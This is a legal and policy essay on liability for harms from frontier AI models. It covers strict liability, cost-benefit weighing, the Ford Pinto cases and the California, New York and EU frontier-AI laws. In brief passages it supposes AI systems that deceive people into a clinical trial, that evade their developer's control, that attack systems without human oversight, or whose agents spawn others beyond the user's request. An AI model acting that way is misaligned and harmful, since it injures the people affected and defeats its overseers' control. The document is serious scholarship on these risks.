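The common law also applies a narrower form of strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI fits this category because its creators admit that they do not know what it can do, for good or ill. In an online comment, Weil quotes his own paper on how the rule would apply. The activity must not be in common usage, and he thinks frontier training meets this condition because it takes so much computing power. The activity must also create a highly significant risk even with reasonable care, and he expects people to dispute whether frontier training does.

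Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would extend the rule to releases. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Dangerous capabilities will also become more common as more developers acquire them. He sees no clear line between a model that can attack a power grid by itself, one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and one that finds flaws in simple code. These models differ in how much harm they are likely to cause, which a court would already weigh in a negligence case. Once many models can attack computer systems, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would not take that into account.

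A legislature does not need to follow the old definition. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a strict-liability bill published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, would classify developing and releasing a frontier model as abnormally dangerous. A developer would have to pay if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. If it had published the weights, it would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by other people's modified versions. The bill contains no exception for a model's benefits, and a developer could not avoid liability by showing that the model had acted on its own.

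In the example, the company would therefore owe the whole $100 billion, no matter how many patients its model had helped. The bill would not forbid the company from releasing the model, but in its decision the company would consider the benefits only to the extent that customers paid for them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary published with the bill, argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a company keeps the evidence about its design and safety choices to itself. Ramakrishnan's rule about egregious behaviour would solve part of that problem. It would help less with the institute's example of a model that helps someone develop a biological weapon, because such a model may have answered accurately and politely, as its developer trained it to.

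His examples of overreach are weak objections to this bill. One stolen wallet or one wrong diagnosis falls far below its thresholds, so ordinary law would still govern those cases. A developer might still make its model too cautious about biology or computer security for fear of a catastrophe, but that would do less harm than preventing it from answering medical questions in general. Choi raises a different doubt. Strict liability is supposed to make the party that knows most about a danger use that knowledge. If developers do not know how to prevent the harm at reasonable cost, the rule only penalises them for releasing anything. People who think frontier models are not ready for release may see that as an advantage.

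### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Ramakrishnan has another objection, which applies directly to catastrophes. Once damages exceed a strictly liable company's assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing more. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. The chance of this is 2% without safeguards, and the developer can choose one of the three safety programmes in the table. The last column adds each programme's cost to the damages the developer can expect to pay under strict liability, assuming it can lose at most $5 billion.

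| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of the harm | Expected harm to the public | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, because upgrading from the advanced programme costs $150 million and saves $800 million. A strictly liable company that cares only about money will choose the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a company a reason to do more, because it may avoid liability altogether if it is careful.

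On his figures, that works only up to a point. The basic programme costs the company $60 million in all, so it would pay $50 million for the advanced one if it were reasonably confident that a court would accept this as enough care. It would never pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, even if that guaranteed it would owe nothing. So if the court applied the formula correctly and insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would choose the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy. A court that accepted the advanced programme would get better safeguards. Real executives have other reasons to avoid disasters, but neither liability rule gives them enough reason in this example.

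Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. If the jury decides that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add $2 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation. He concedes that existing law is an obstacle, because courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation, which here would be 200 times. He also suggests requiring developers to buy insurance before they use dangerous models, so that they would first have to satisfy an insurer.

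Congress did nearly the opposite for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident, which in effect makes the public bear the largest risks in return for electricity. Weil thinks this would be a mistake for AI, because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make AI systems of any given level of ability safe.

### Which benefits count

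If a court or regulator weighs the benefits of a release, it has to decide which ones count. American consumer law has addressed this question in some detail. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, can forbid "unfair" business practices. In the 1970s it used this power so broadly, at one point proposing to ban much television advertising to children, that Congress briefly cut off its funding. The FTC (1980) then adopted a policy statement with a narrower test, which Congress put into law in 1994. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) explains that the agency can declare a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions: the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition".

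The FTC's test for unfair practices resembles the "substantial and unjustifiable" risk of criminal law. In *Weigh the Label, Not the Tractor*, Ohlhausen (2015), then an FTC commissioner, reads "substantial" as a threshold that the injury must pass before any weighing begins. The fixed-minimum reading of the Model Penal Code treats "substantial" the same way. Hand's formula has no such threshold, so even a tiny risk calls for a precaution if the precaution's burden is small enough.

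Her main point is that the agency should count only the benefits of the practice it is challenging, not those of the whole product. The tractor in her title comes from a 1984 case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray hot fuel on the driver when he opened the cap. The company had failed to warn its customers properly. It could have sold the same tractors with a proper warning, so their usefulness did not count as a benefit of leaving the warning out. She applies the same reasoning to a 2014 settlement with Apple over in-app purchases, some of which children had made without their parents' consent. The benefits of Apple's platform as a whole could not excuse the way it handled those purchases. Another commissioner, Joshua Wright, dissented.

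For a model release, this rule would exclude many of the benefits that companies claim for AI. A company that skips a filter against questions about dangerous pathogens can count the legitimate research that the filter would have blocked, but not everything the model does for medicine, because the model could do most of that with the filter in place. Ramakrishnan wants courts to consider benefits, but he also warns against asking too generally whether they justify the risk. Releasing a model that diagnoses diseases may be worth the risk even if releasing a fully autonomous agent is not.

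The benefits of a release also count for less if the company could have achieved them more safely. Suppose a company defends a public release by saying that the model helps engineers find and fix flaws in their software. If it could have given the model to those engineers first, it can count only the extra benefit of reaching everyone else. The company would have to show that restricted access would have left out many people who needed the model, or would have come too late.

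The company's own profits are a weaker argument. The statute lists only benefits to consumers and competition. Hand's formula does count the defendant's expenses, such as a bargee's wages or the $50 million safeguard. But suppose the company would also lose $40 million in profit during the month's delay because its customers would buy from a competitor instead. Most of that money would go to the competitor, and the customers would still get their help, so society would lose much less than $40 million. The separate argument that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway concerns the risk rather than the benefit.

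It also matters who benefits. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, observes that developers and their customers capture most of the gains from more capable AI, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. The FTC's test partly accounts for this, because it doesn't count injuries that people could reasonably have avoided. People can stop using a chatbot they dislike, but they can't avoid an epidemic that way. A company could reply that medical discoveries help everyone, including people who have never used its model. That reply is fair if the release's benefit is a medical discovery, but not if it is a month's help with spreadsheets.

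The benefits of a release may be as uncertain as the harms. The FTC's policy statement excludes "merely speculative" harms, though it accepts a significant risk of concrete harm, and it sets no matching standard for benefits. If a court discounts the risk of an epidemic because none has happened, it should also discount a cure that doesn't yet exist, by asking how likely the cure is and whether this release would bring it closer. Existing use is better evidence than forecasts, and a company that has already released similar models can at least show how people use them. But the burden of proof favours the company. The FTC has to show that the benefits do not outweigh the injury, and a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the risk was unjustifiable. Doubtful benefits might therefore help a company more in a criminal trial than in a civil one.

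### Small benefits for many people against a few deaths

Some people reject this kind of balancing as too utilitarian for law. Suppose a court values a life at $10 million, and a precaution would prevent ten deaths in expectation. If the precaution would deprive each of 100 million users of slightly more than a dollar's worth of convenience, the company does not have to take it under the formula. Many people would say the company still owes the ten victims something, however much everyone else benefits. On this view, a lawsuit settles what one person owes another, so benefits to strangers are not a defense against the victim's claim. Some who hold this view would make a company compensate people it harms even when its conduct was reasonable. Jurors may also object to a company that has made such a calculation, as they did in litigation against Ford over the Pinto.

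Ramakrishnan takes the objection seriously and believes that ideas of justice between the parties are at the core of tort law. But he thinks that when the danger is something like a biological catastrophe, the number of people at stake may matter far more than fairness between two litigants. He also points out that strict liability can wrong people by keeping useful defensive tools off the market, so that those who needed the tools suffer because of a rule meant to protect others.

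Ramakrishnan would refuse compensation to some victims if paying them would deprive many others of something valuable, but he does not think the general good justifies every burden on victims. Some scholars would make injured people prove fault even after an egregious malfunction, because this helps the public by exposing a company's internal decisions. Ramakrishnan finds that morally doubtful, since someone who probably deserves to win would have to pay extra legal costs for other people's benefit.

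## The Ford Pinto: a company tried for reckless homicide over a product it sold

The Ford Pinto was a cheap small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire if another vehicle hit it from behind. In 1978 a civil jury in California ordered Ford to pay more than $125 million over one such fire. Two years later a criminal jury in Indiana acquitted the company of reckless homicide over another. The defect was much the same in both cases, but the juries saw very different evidence.

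### What the California jury saw

On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a freeway. The driver behind her braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour but still hit the Pinto, which caught fire. Gray died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. He and Gray's family sued Ford.

The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) describes the evidence from the six-month trial, reading it in favour of the winning side. Ford wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The styling put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's tests, impacts at about 21 miles per hour punctured the tank. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour in a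 collision like Gray's.

Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that Ford's top managers knew all this and went ahead to save money. The jury also saw a report from a management meeting in April 1971, before the 1972 model went on sale. It recommended waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit a protective cover or liner to the tanks of all Ford's cars. The part cost $4 to $8 per car, and the delay would save $20.9 million.

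The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and gave Gray's family $559,680. The trial judge made Grimshaw choose between a new trial and a reduced punitive award of $3.5 million. He took the reduced award, and the appeals court upheld it.

Punitive damages required malice, which Ford said meant an intention to hurt someone. The Court of Appeal held that "conscious disregard" of the probability of injury was enough. That is close to criminal recklessness, though the phrase doesn't mention weighing the reasons for taking the risk. Ford also objected that the trial judge had told jurors to consider the "possible results" of its conduct, since almost any design could injure someone. The court agreed that "probability" was the more accurate word but did not think the difference had affected the verdict.

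### What the Indiana jury saw

On 10 August 1978 a van ran into the back of a 1973 Pinto on an Indiana highway. The fire killed three teenagers, the sisters Judy and Lynn Ulrich and their cousin Donna. A grand jury indicted Ford. The law professor Epstein recounts in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* that the company faced two counts for each death, one for recklessly causing it and one for recklessly creating a substantial risk of bodily harm. The maximum fine was $30,000.

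Prosecutors charged Ford under a 1977 state law that allowed them to charge corporations, according to Fulton County Post's *Landmark 1980 trial against Ford put Winamac in spotlight*. Ford had designed and built the car years before the law passed, so the case was narrower than the publicity suggested. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on legal and moral blame, describes the case as concerned with Ford's recall rather than the design itself. Two months before the crash, Ford had agreed to recall the cars and fit a longer filler pipe, a new seal and a plastic shield for the tank. Ford's lawyer, James Neal, defended the design anyway, in case the jurors thought it was on trial.

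The judge excluded Ford's crash tests on earlier Pintos from evidence because the 1973 model had a different design. In February 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors* reported that he thought he had already allowed too much evidence, and that he then refused several documents the prosecutor considered crucial. So the jurors did not see the test results at the centre of the California case. They did hear Copp testify to his sharp reservations about the car. They also heard that more than 90% of American cars had their fuel tanks in the same place as the Pinto's.

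The prosecution also had difficulty proving causation. It said the van was going only 15 miles per hour faster than the Pinto, a difference at which a better tank might have held. But a hospital orderly testified that Judy Ulrich had told him, shortly before she died, that they had stopped on the road to pick up their fuel cap. If so, the impact was probably much harder, and a safer design might not have saved them.

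WRTV's *1980* reports that the jury found Ford not guilty on 13 March 1980 and that jurors said the state had not presented enough evidence. The prosecutor had a budget of $20,000. Ford was paying at least $27,000 a month just to rent nine apartments for its staff, according to a local estimate in press reports reprinted in Pulaski History's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later*. The acquittal is weak evidence that the design was acceptable, because the jury did not have the best evidence against the design.

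### The memo that was not about the Pinto

The Pinto is famous mainly for a memo. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) said that Ford had put off cheap improvements for eight years because an internal cost-benefit analysis showed they would not pay. The magazine printed the figures from that analysis, *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). A change costing $11 per vehicle would cost $137 million across 12.5 million cars and light trucks. It would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires, a benefit of $49.5 million at $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle.

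The calculation is real, but its heading refers to a rollover test in a federal safety standard, while the Pinto's problem was rear-end crashes. WardsAuto reports that Gary Schwartz, a law professor who investigated the case in 1991, found that Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators about American vehicles in general. The memo put a price on life because the regulators did, and it did not discuss lawsuits. Its figures also suggest that it covered more than the Pinto, because Mother Jones counted only a little over two million Pintos on the road.

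The Court of Appeal also did not rely on the memo when it upheld the finding of malice. It condemned Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", but the document it had described was the April 1971 report about delaying the tank protection. That report did cover the Pinto, and the court's account of it mentions the money saved but no estimate of the injuries. Correcting the story about the memo therefore does not clear Ford.

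The mistake has lasted, even among scholars. According to Epstein, the Indiana prosecutors said Ford had refused to fit a $10 part to 20 million vehicles to prevent 180 deaths, which looks like a garbled version of the memo. Twenty years later, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still described an $11 alteration to each Pinto.

The memo does have a serious flaw, which is that it sets too low a price on a life. Car companies at the time based their figures on court awards, which mainly compensate a family for what it has lost. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that they should have used what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If workers accept an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, then 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation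 was using that figure when he wrote. Prices had risen roughly fivefold since the memo, so the equivalent at the time of the memo would have been about $1.8 million. At that price, preventing 180 deaths was worth more than $300 million, so the $137 million change was clearly worth making.

It is also less clear that the Pinto was unusually dangerous than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* cites figures that Schwartz collected. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars generally. For deaths in rear-end fires alone, the Pinto's rate was 2.74 against 2.24 for comparable cars, or about 22% higher. As with Nathan Hall's skiing, the size of the risk depends on how narrowly one describes it. The narrow comparison seems right here, because Ford could have fixed the tank without making the car worse in other crashes.

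### Can weighing costs against lives be a crime?

Epstein thinks Indiana should never have prosecuted. Civil courts expect manufacturers to apply something like the Carroll Towing formula, and a careful company that does so will foresee some accidents and rightly choose not to prevent them. He finds it absurd that a company could be convicted for making a calculation that civil law encourages. Nor should an honest error in the calculation make the company criminally liable. To prove recklessness, he says, the state had to show that Ford's own officials believed the car was unreasonably dangerous. Presumably they didn't, since Ford's engineers let their families drive Pintos.

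Epstein is right that weighing costs against lives cannot in itself be the offence, since any company that sells cars has to stop adding safety features at some point. But his test favours defendants more than Simons's preferred reading of the Model Penal Code does, because it excuses anyone who honestly believed the risk was justified. An executive who sincerely valued a stranger's life at $1,000 would have a defence.

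His complaint about fair notice is stronger. The Indiana jury could decide whether a car should survive a rear impact at 20 miles per hour or at 40, and no manufacturer could have known the answer in advance. An AI developer would be in a worse position, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how well a model resists misuse.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Recklessness requires awareness, and a company is aware of things only through its people. Courts have used several rules to decide which people count. Under *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, and the US Supreme Court extended this rule to crimes in 1909. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) distinguishes this rule from a narrower one based on the intent of senior officers. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes a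 similar rule, the identification doctrine, which looks to the company's "directing mind", and a much broader one that adds together what different employees know.

Suppose a tester at an AI company discovers a new model can help someone make a pathogen, but assumes the filter will block such requests. An engineer knows an easy way past the filter, but thinks the model has no dangerous capabilities. The executive who approves the release hasn't heard about the pathogen finding or the way past the filter.

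| Rule | Whose knowledge counts | Is the company aware of the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| *Respondeat superior* | Any one employee doing their job | Probably not, since no single person sees it |
| Identification doctrine | The people who direct the company | No |
| Collective knowledge | All the employees together | Arguably yes |

Collective knowledge is a poor fit for recklessness. It can show that the company held all the information, but conscious disregard suggests that somebody put the facts together and went ahead anyway. Without some rule of collective knowledge, though, a company could protect itself by keeping its departments from talking to each other.

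The California court did not have to combine what different employees knew, because the crash results had reached senior management. One vice president chaired the meeting at which Ford discussed the tests and put off the repairs, and another had admitted to Copp that he knew the results. Two engineers also knew, but told Copp they were powerless to change the design. Ford argued that the engineers were not managers. The Court of Appeal answered that the engineers had either raised the problem with management or kept quiet because they knew management's attitude, and that in both cases people with managerial authority had made the decision. A frontier developer that sends its test results to named executives before each release would create a similar record of what those executives knew.

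Companies now also use AI systems to search their own records, and Perrier proposes a way to measure what such a company knows. Perrier scores each method of finding a fact by multiplying its speed by its reliability. Speed is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*), where *t* is the time the method takes and *T* is a reference time suited to the context. Reliability is one minus the error rate. The company counts as knowing the fact if its highest-scoring method passes a threshold that depends on the legal standard and the stakes.

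With a reference time of one hour, an AI search tool that finds a warning in six minutes with a 5% error rate scores 0.91 × 0.95, or 0.86. Staff who need 40 hours to find it by hand, with a 1% error rate, score 0.02. If the threshold is 0.8, the company counts as knowing about the warning if it has the tool, but not otherwise.

This seems a reasonable measure of what a company could easily have found out. That makes it more useful for negligence than for recklessness, because a company may be able to find a document in six minutes even if nobody there has ever thought to look. It would also help only with facts already in the files. If nobody has tested whether a model can help make a pathogen, searching the files won't reveal the answer.

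Mukherjee and Chang address a different gap, in cases where AI agents act with little supervision. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it sends out other agents that reproduce protected material on a large scale. The user's instruction was lawful, and the agents are not legal persons. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that courts treat the system's goals, its ability to predict outcomes and its safety features as evidence of what the people behind it intended and foresaw, and how much care they took. If a company let AI agents run its pre-release tests, for instance, a court could look at what the company told them to test for. But poor instructions might show only carelessness, which is not enough for recklessness.

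### How jurors react to a risk analysis

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. The award, later cut to about $1 billion, was so large partly because the company had analysed the risk of burns and the cost of design changes. In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi tested whether such an analysis in itself makes jurors angrier. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a written case about a car accident. The versions differed in whether the company had done a risk analysis before deciding against a safety improvement and, if so, what kind.

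Mock jurors were no less likely to award punitive damages when the company had done a sound analysis. They imposed a larger penalty if the company had used the higher value of life that government agencies use, even though that value gives more weight to saving lives. Viscusi thinks the figure acted as an anchor that pulled their awards upwards.

In later experiments, Viscusi (2002) found that the size of awards depended on how the company presented its analysis, and that model jury instructions did not solve the problem. Judges did better than jurors. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that jurors made especially large errors about harms that were very unlikely and very severe, as are most of the catastrophes people fear from frontier models. But the almost 100 judges in Viscusi's *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* also made systematic errors about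 such harms.

Hindsight adds to this. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave participants evidence about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. One group imagined a hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should take the precaution. Another imagined a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution. Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution necessary, but 57% of the second found negligence. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

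These experiments can isolate a cause more cleanly than any study of real verdicts. If otherwise identical cases produce different awards, the detail that changed is probably responsible. The experiments are much worse at predicting what a real jury will do. Survey respondents read a summary, while the jurors in Grimshaw's case listened to witnesses for six months and then had to agree with each other. MacCoun finds Viscusi's result unsurprising, but thinks simulations can show that a bias exists, not how large it is in real trials. Judges also correct juries, as the trial judge did when he cut Grimshaw's punitive award by 97%.

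Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, criticises related work by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie, and points out that Exxon funded it while fighting a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill. The funding is a reason to examine the work closely, but it does not make the results wrong. A more important limitation here is that these experiments concern civil cases, so they do not show whether mock jurors would also convict a company more readily because it had written down the risk.

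### What a written risk estimate does for each side

Suppose again that a company's staff put the chance of an epidemic at 1 in 10,000, with a million deaths if it happens. Some developers now publish risk reports, and even an internal estimate would probably come out in a lawsuit. In a negligence case, the estimate would help the company by showing that it had looked for the danger and thought about safeguards. But it would also give the plaintiff numbers to use against the company. The estimate implies 100 expected deaths, which at $10 million each come to $1 billion. If the company had skipped a $50 million safeguard that would have halved the risk, the plaintiff's lawyer could compare that cost with the $500 million of expected harm it would have prevented, without having to persuade the jury to accept his own estimate of the probability.

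In a prosecution or a claim for punitive damages, the estimate would prove that the company was aware of the risk. It may also be the best evidence that the company's leaders honestly thought the release was worth the risk. In Epstein's view, that belief would decide the case in their favour.

A company that never estimated the risk has less evidence that it took care and is more likely to lose a negligence suit. But it is also harder to convict, and the lack of an estimate helps it more as the accusation gets more serious.

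Viscusi believes car companies learned to avoid risk analyses after juries punished them for earlier ones. In 2014 General Motors paid a $35 million fine, the maximum, for failing to report a faulty ignition switch that had caused 13 documented deaths. The company's 315-page investigation report mentioned no safety study of the switch. Staff were told to avoid the word "defect", and they used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to do something that everyone knew would not happen. Viscusi thinks GM was probably reacting to the earlier verdicts, but his evidence is circumstantial, and a company can neglect safety simply because it is expensive.

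He proposes giving companies legal protection for their risk analyses, while asking them to value lives more highly. Some protection for honest weighing of risks against costs seems sensible, but a broad rule could have kept the April 1971 report from the Grimshaw jury. That report was some of the best evidence that Ford had postponed a cheap repair to save money. A judge would have to decide whether such a report was an honest analysis or evidence of wrongdoing before the jury could see it.

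### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan sees the same problem in AI, with higher stakes. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help make a pathogen. If a thorough test confirms this, the developer must either delay the release or go ahead with proof of the danger in its files. If it doesn't run the test, it can release the model on time and later say that nobody knew. Society depends on developers to discover these risks, because few others have the access or the expertise. He concludes that liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

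Refusing to look for dangers can also be culpable. Epstein, who defends Ford on nearly every point, says a company would show reckless disregard if it refused to run any safety tests out of utter indifference to its customers. Perrier adds that wilful blindness becomes easier to prove as information becomes cheaper, because a company has no good excuse for avoiding a search that costs almost nothing. A company that does not test may also be negligent, regardless of what it knew.

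This reply works best against a company that does no testing. Wilful blindness requires a deliberate choice to avoid knowledge, so a prosecutor would first have to show that somebody suspected the danger. A developer that runs the usual tests but stops before the most thorough ones has less obviously made that choice. It can say that it tested the model and that nobody knew a little more training would bring out the dangerous ability. Ramakrishnan's worry therefore still applies to careless testing, which is probably more common than no testing.

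He proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts empowered to ensure that developers investigate properly. The Pinto case offers some support for this. Ford ran its crash tests partly to find out whether the car would meet a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks, and without that proposal the Grimshaw jury might have seen fewer test results.

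## AI laws in California, New York and the European Union: which risks they forbid and which they only require companies to report

California, New York and the European Union all require frontier developers by law to look for catastrophic dangers before anyone is hurt. Both state legislatures also passed a ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk" of disaster. California's governor vetoed his state's ban and New York repealed its own, so both states now mostly require developers to publish and report. The EU goes further. Companies that sign its code of practice promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, although each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

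### California's vetoed ban on unreasonable risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It barred a developer from releasing such a model to the public "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The same ban applied to the developer's internal use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance.

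The bill's definition of critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also included harm on that same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

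It did not define "unreasonable risk" either. The phrase comes from negligence law, so a court would probably have compared the danger with the burden of reducing it, as in the Carroll Towing formula, and could also have considered the benefits of the release. The ban therefore required neither awareness of the risk nor a gross deviation from reasonable conduct, which made it wider than criminal recklessness.

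Much of the ban duplicated what negligence law already requires. Its main addition was that the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release before anyone was hurt. The Attorney General could also have sought a fine if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the market price of the computing power used in training, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing.

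A senior officer would also have had to sign an annual statement assessing the risk that the company's safety rules would fail to prevent a critical harm. In a later lawsuit, that statement would have been good evidence of what the company's leaders knew.

### What SB 53 requires instead

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident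 in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition covers only harm from a "single incident," so a model that contributed to a hundred deaths one at a time would fall outside it, however clear its role was. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

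The definition also excludes the risk from information that people can already find in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This is a limited test of marginal risk, because a developer can compare its model's answers with textbooks and websites but not with the answers of a rival's chatbot.

The law sets the severity threshold at 50 people or $1 billion, but for probability it requires only a "material" risk and doesn't define the term. Unlike *People v. Hall*, it doesn't explicitly accept a lower probability when the harm is graver. On its face, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 51 people is as much a catastrophic risk as a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million, though a court could read "material" as depending on the size of the harm.

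Under California's SB 53, a finding of catastrophic risk does not bar a developer from releasing a model. The law places its main duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and review these measures before deciding to release a model. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal deployment, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

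The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that releases a dangerous model therefore faces less legal risk under SB 53 if it admits the danger than if it denies it.

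One provision comes close to a ban by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company has committed in its framework not to release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one breaks the law. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so it could apparently relax a threshold, release the model and explain the change a few weeks later. A company that never promised to withhold a model would not have to change its framework before releasing one.

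SB 53 also has weaknesses in coverage and enforcement. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so duties that apply to each frontier model, such as the report at release, may not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition. The law also doesn't require an outside audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for safety who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

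### New York's ban and its repeal

New York's RAISE Act originally included a ban much like the one in SB 1047. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not release a frontier model when that would pose an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused either through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The Attorney General could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

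Even this ban might not have covered the case that worries people most, in which a user causes the harm. The Act attributed harm inflicted by another person to the developer only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, and better design or safeguards could have prevented or reduced it. A defence lawyer for the company whose staff put the chance of a user starting an epidemic at 1 in 10,000 would argue that such an unlikely event was not a probable consequence of the company's activities. A New York court could have agreed, although the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a similar reading of "probability" in Hall's case.

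Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Epstein made a similar complaint about fair notice in the Pinto prosecution. The objection is fair for the words "unreasonable risk", but ordinary negligence law, which already applies to the same companies, is no more specific.

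New York later repealed the ban. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaces the earlier article with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' laws, confirms that the new version drops the ban.

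New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and can make rules, including further reporting requirements. Those rules must implement the Act, so the office probably could not use them to restore the ban.

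The amended Act contains one new prohibition. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and has paid its share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The prohibition will apply however safe the model is, and a developer that meets these requirements will still be allowed to release a dangerous one.

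### The European code's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", its term for the large-scale dangers such models pose. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Under its central rule, a company proceeds with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

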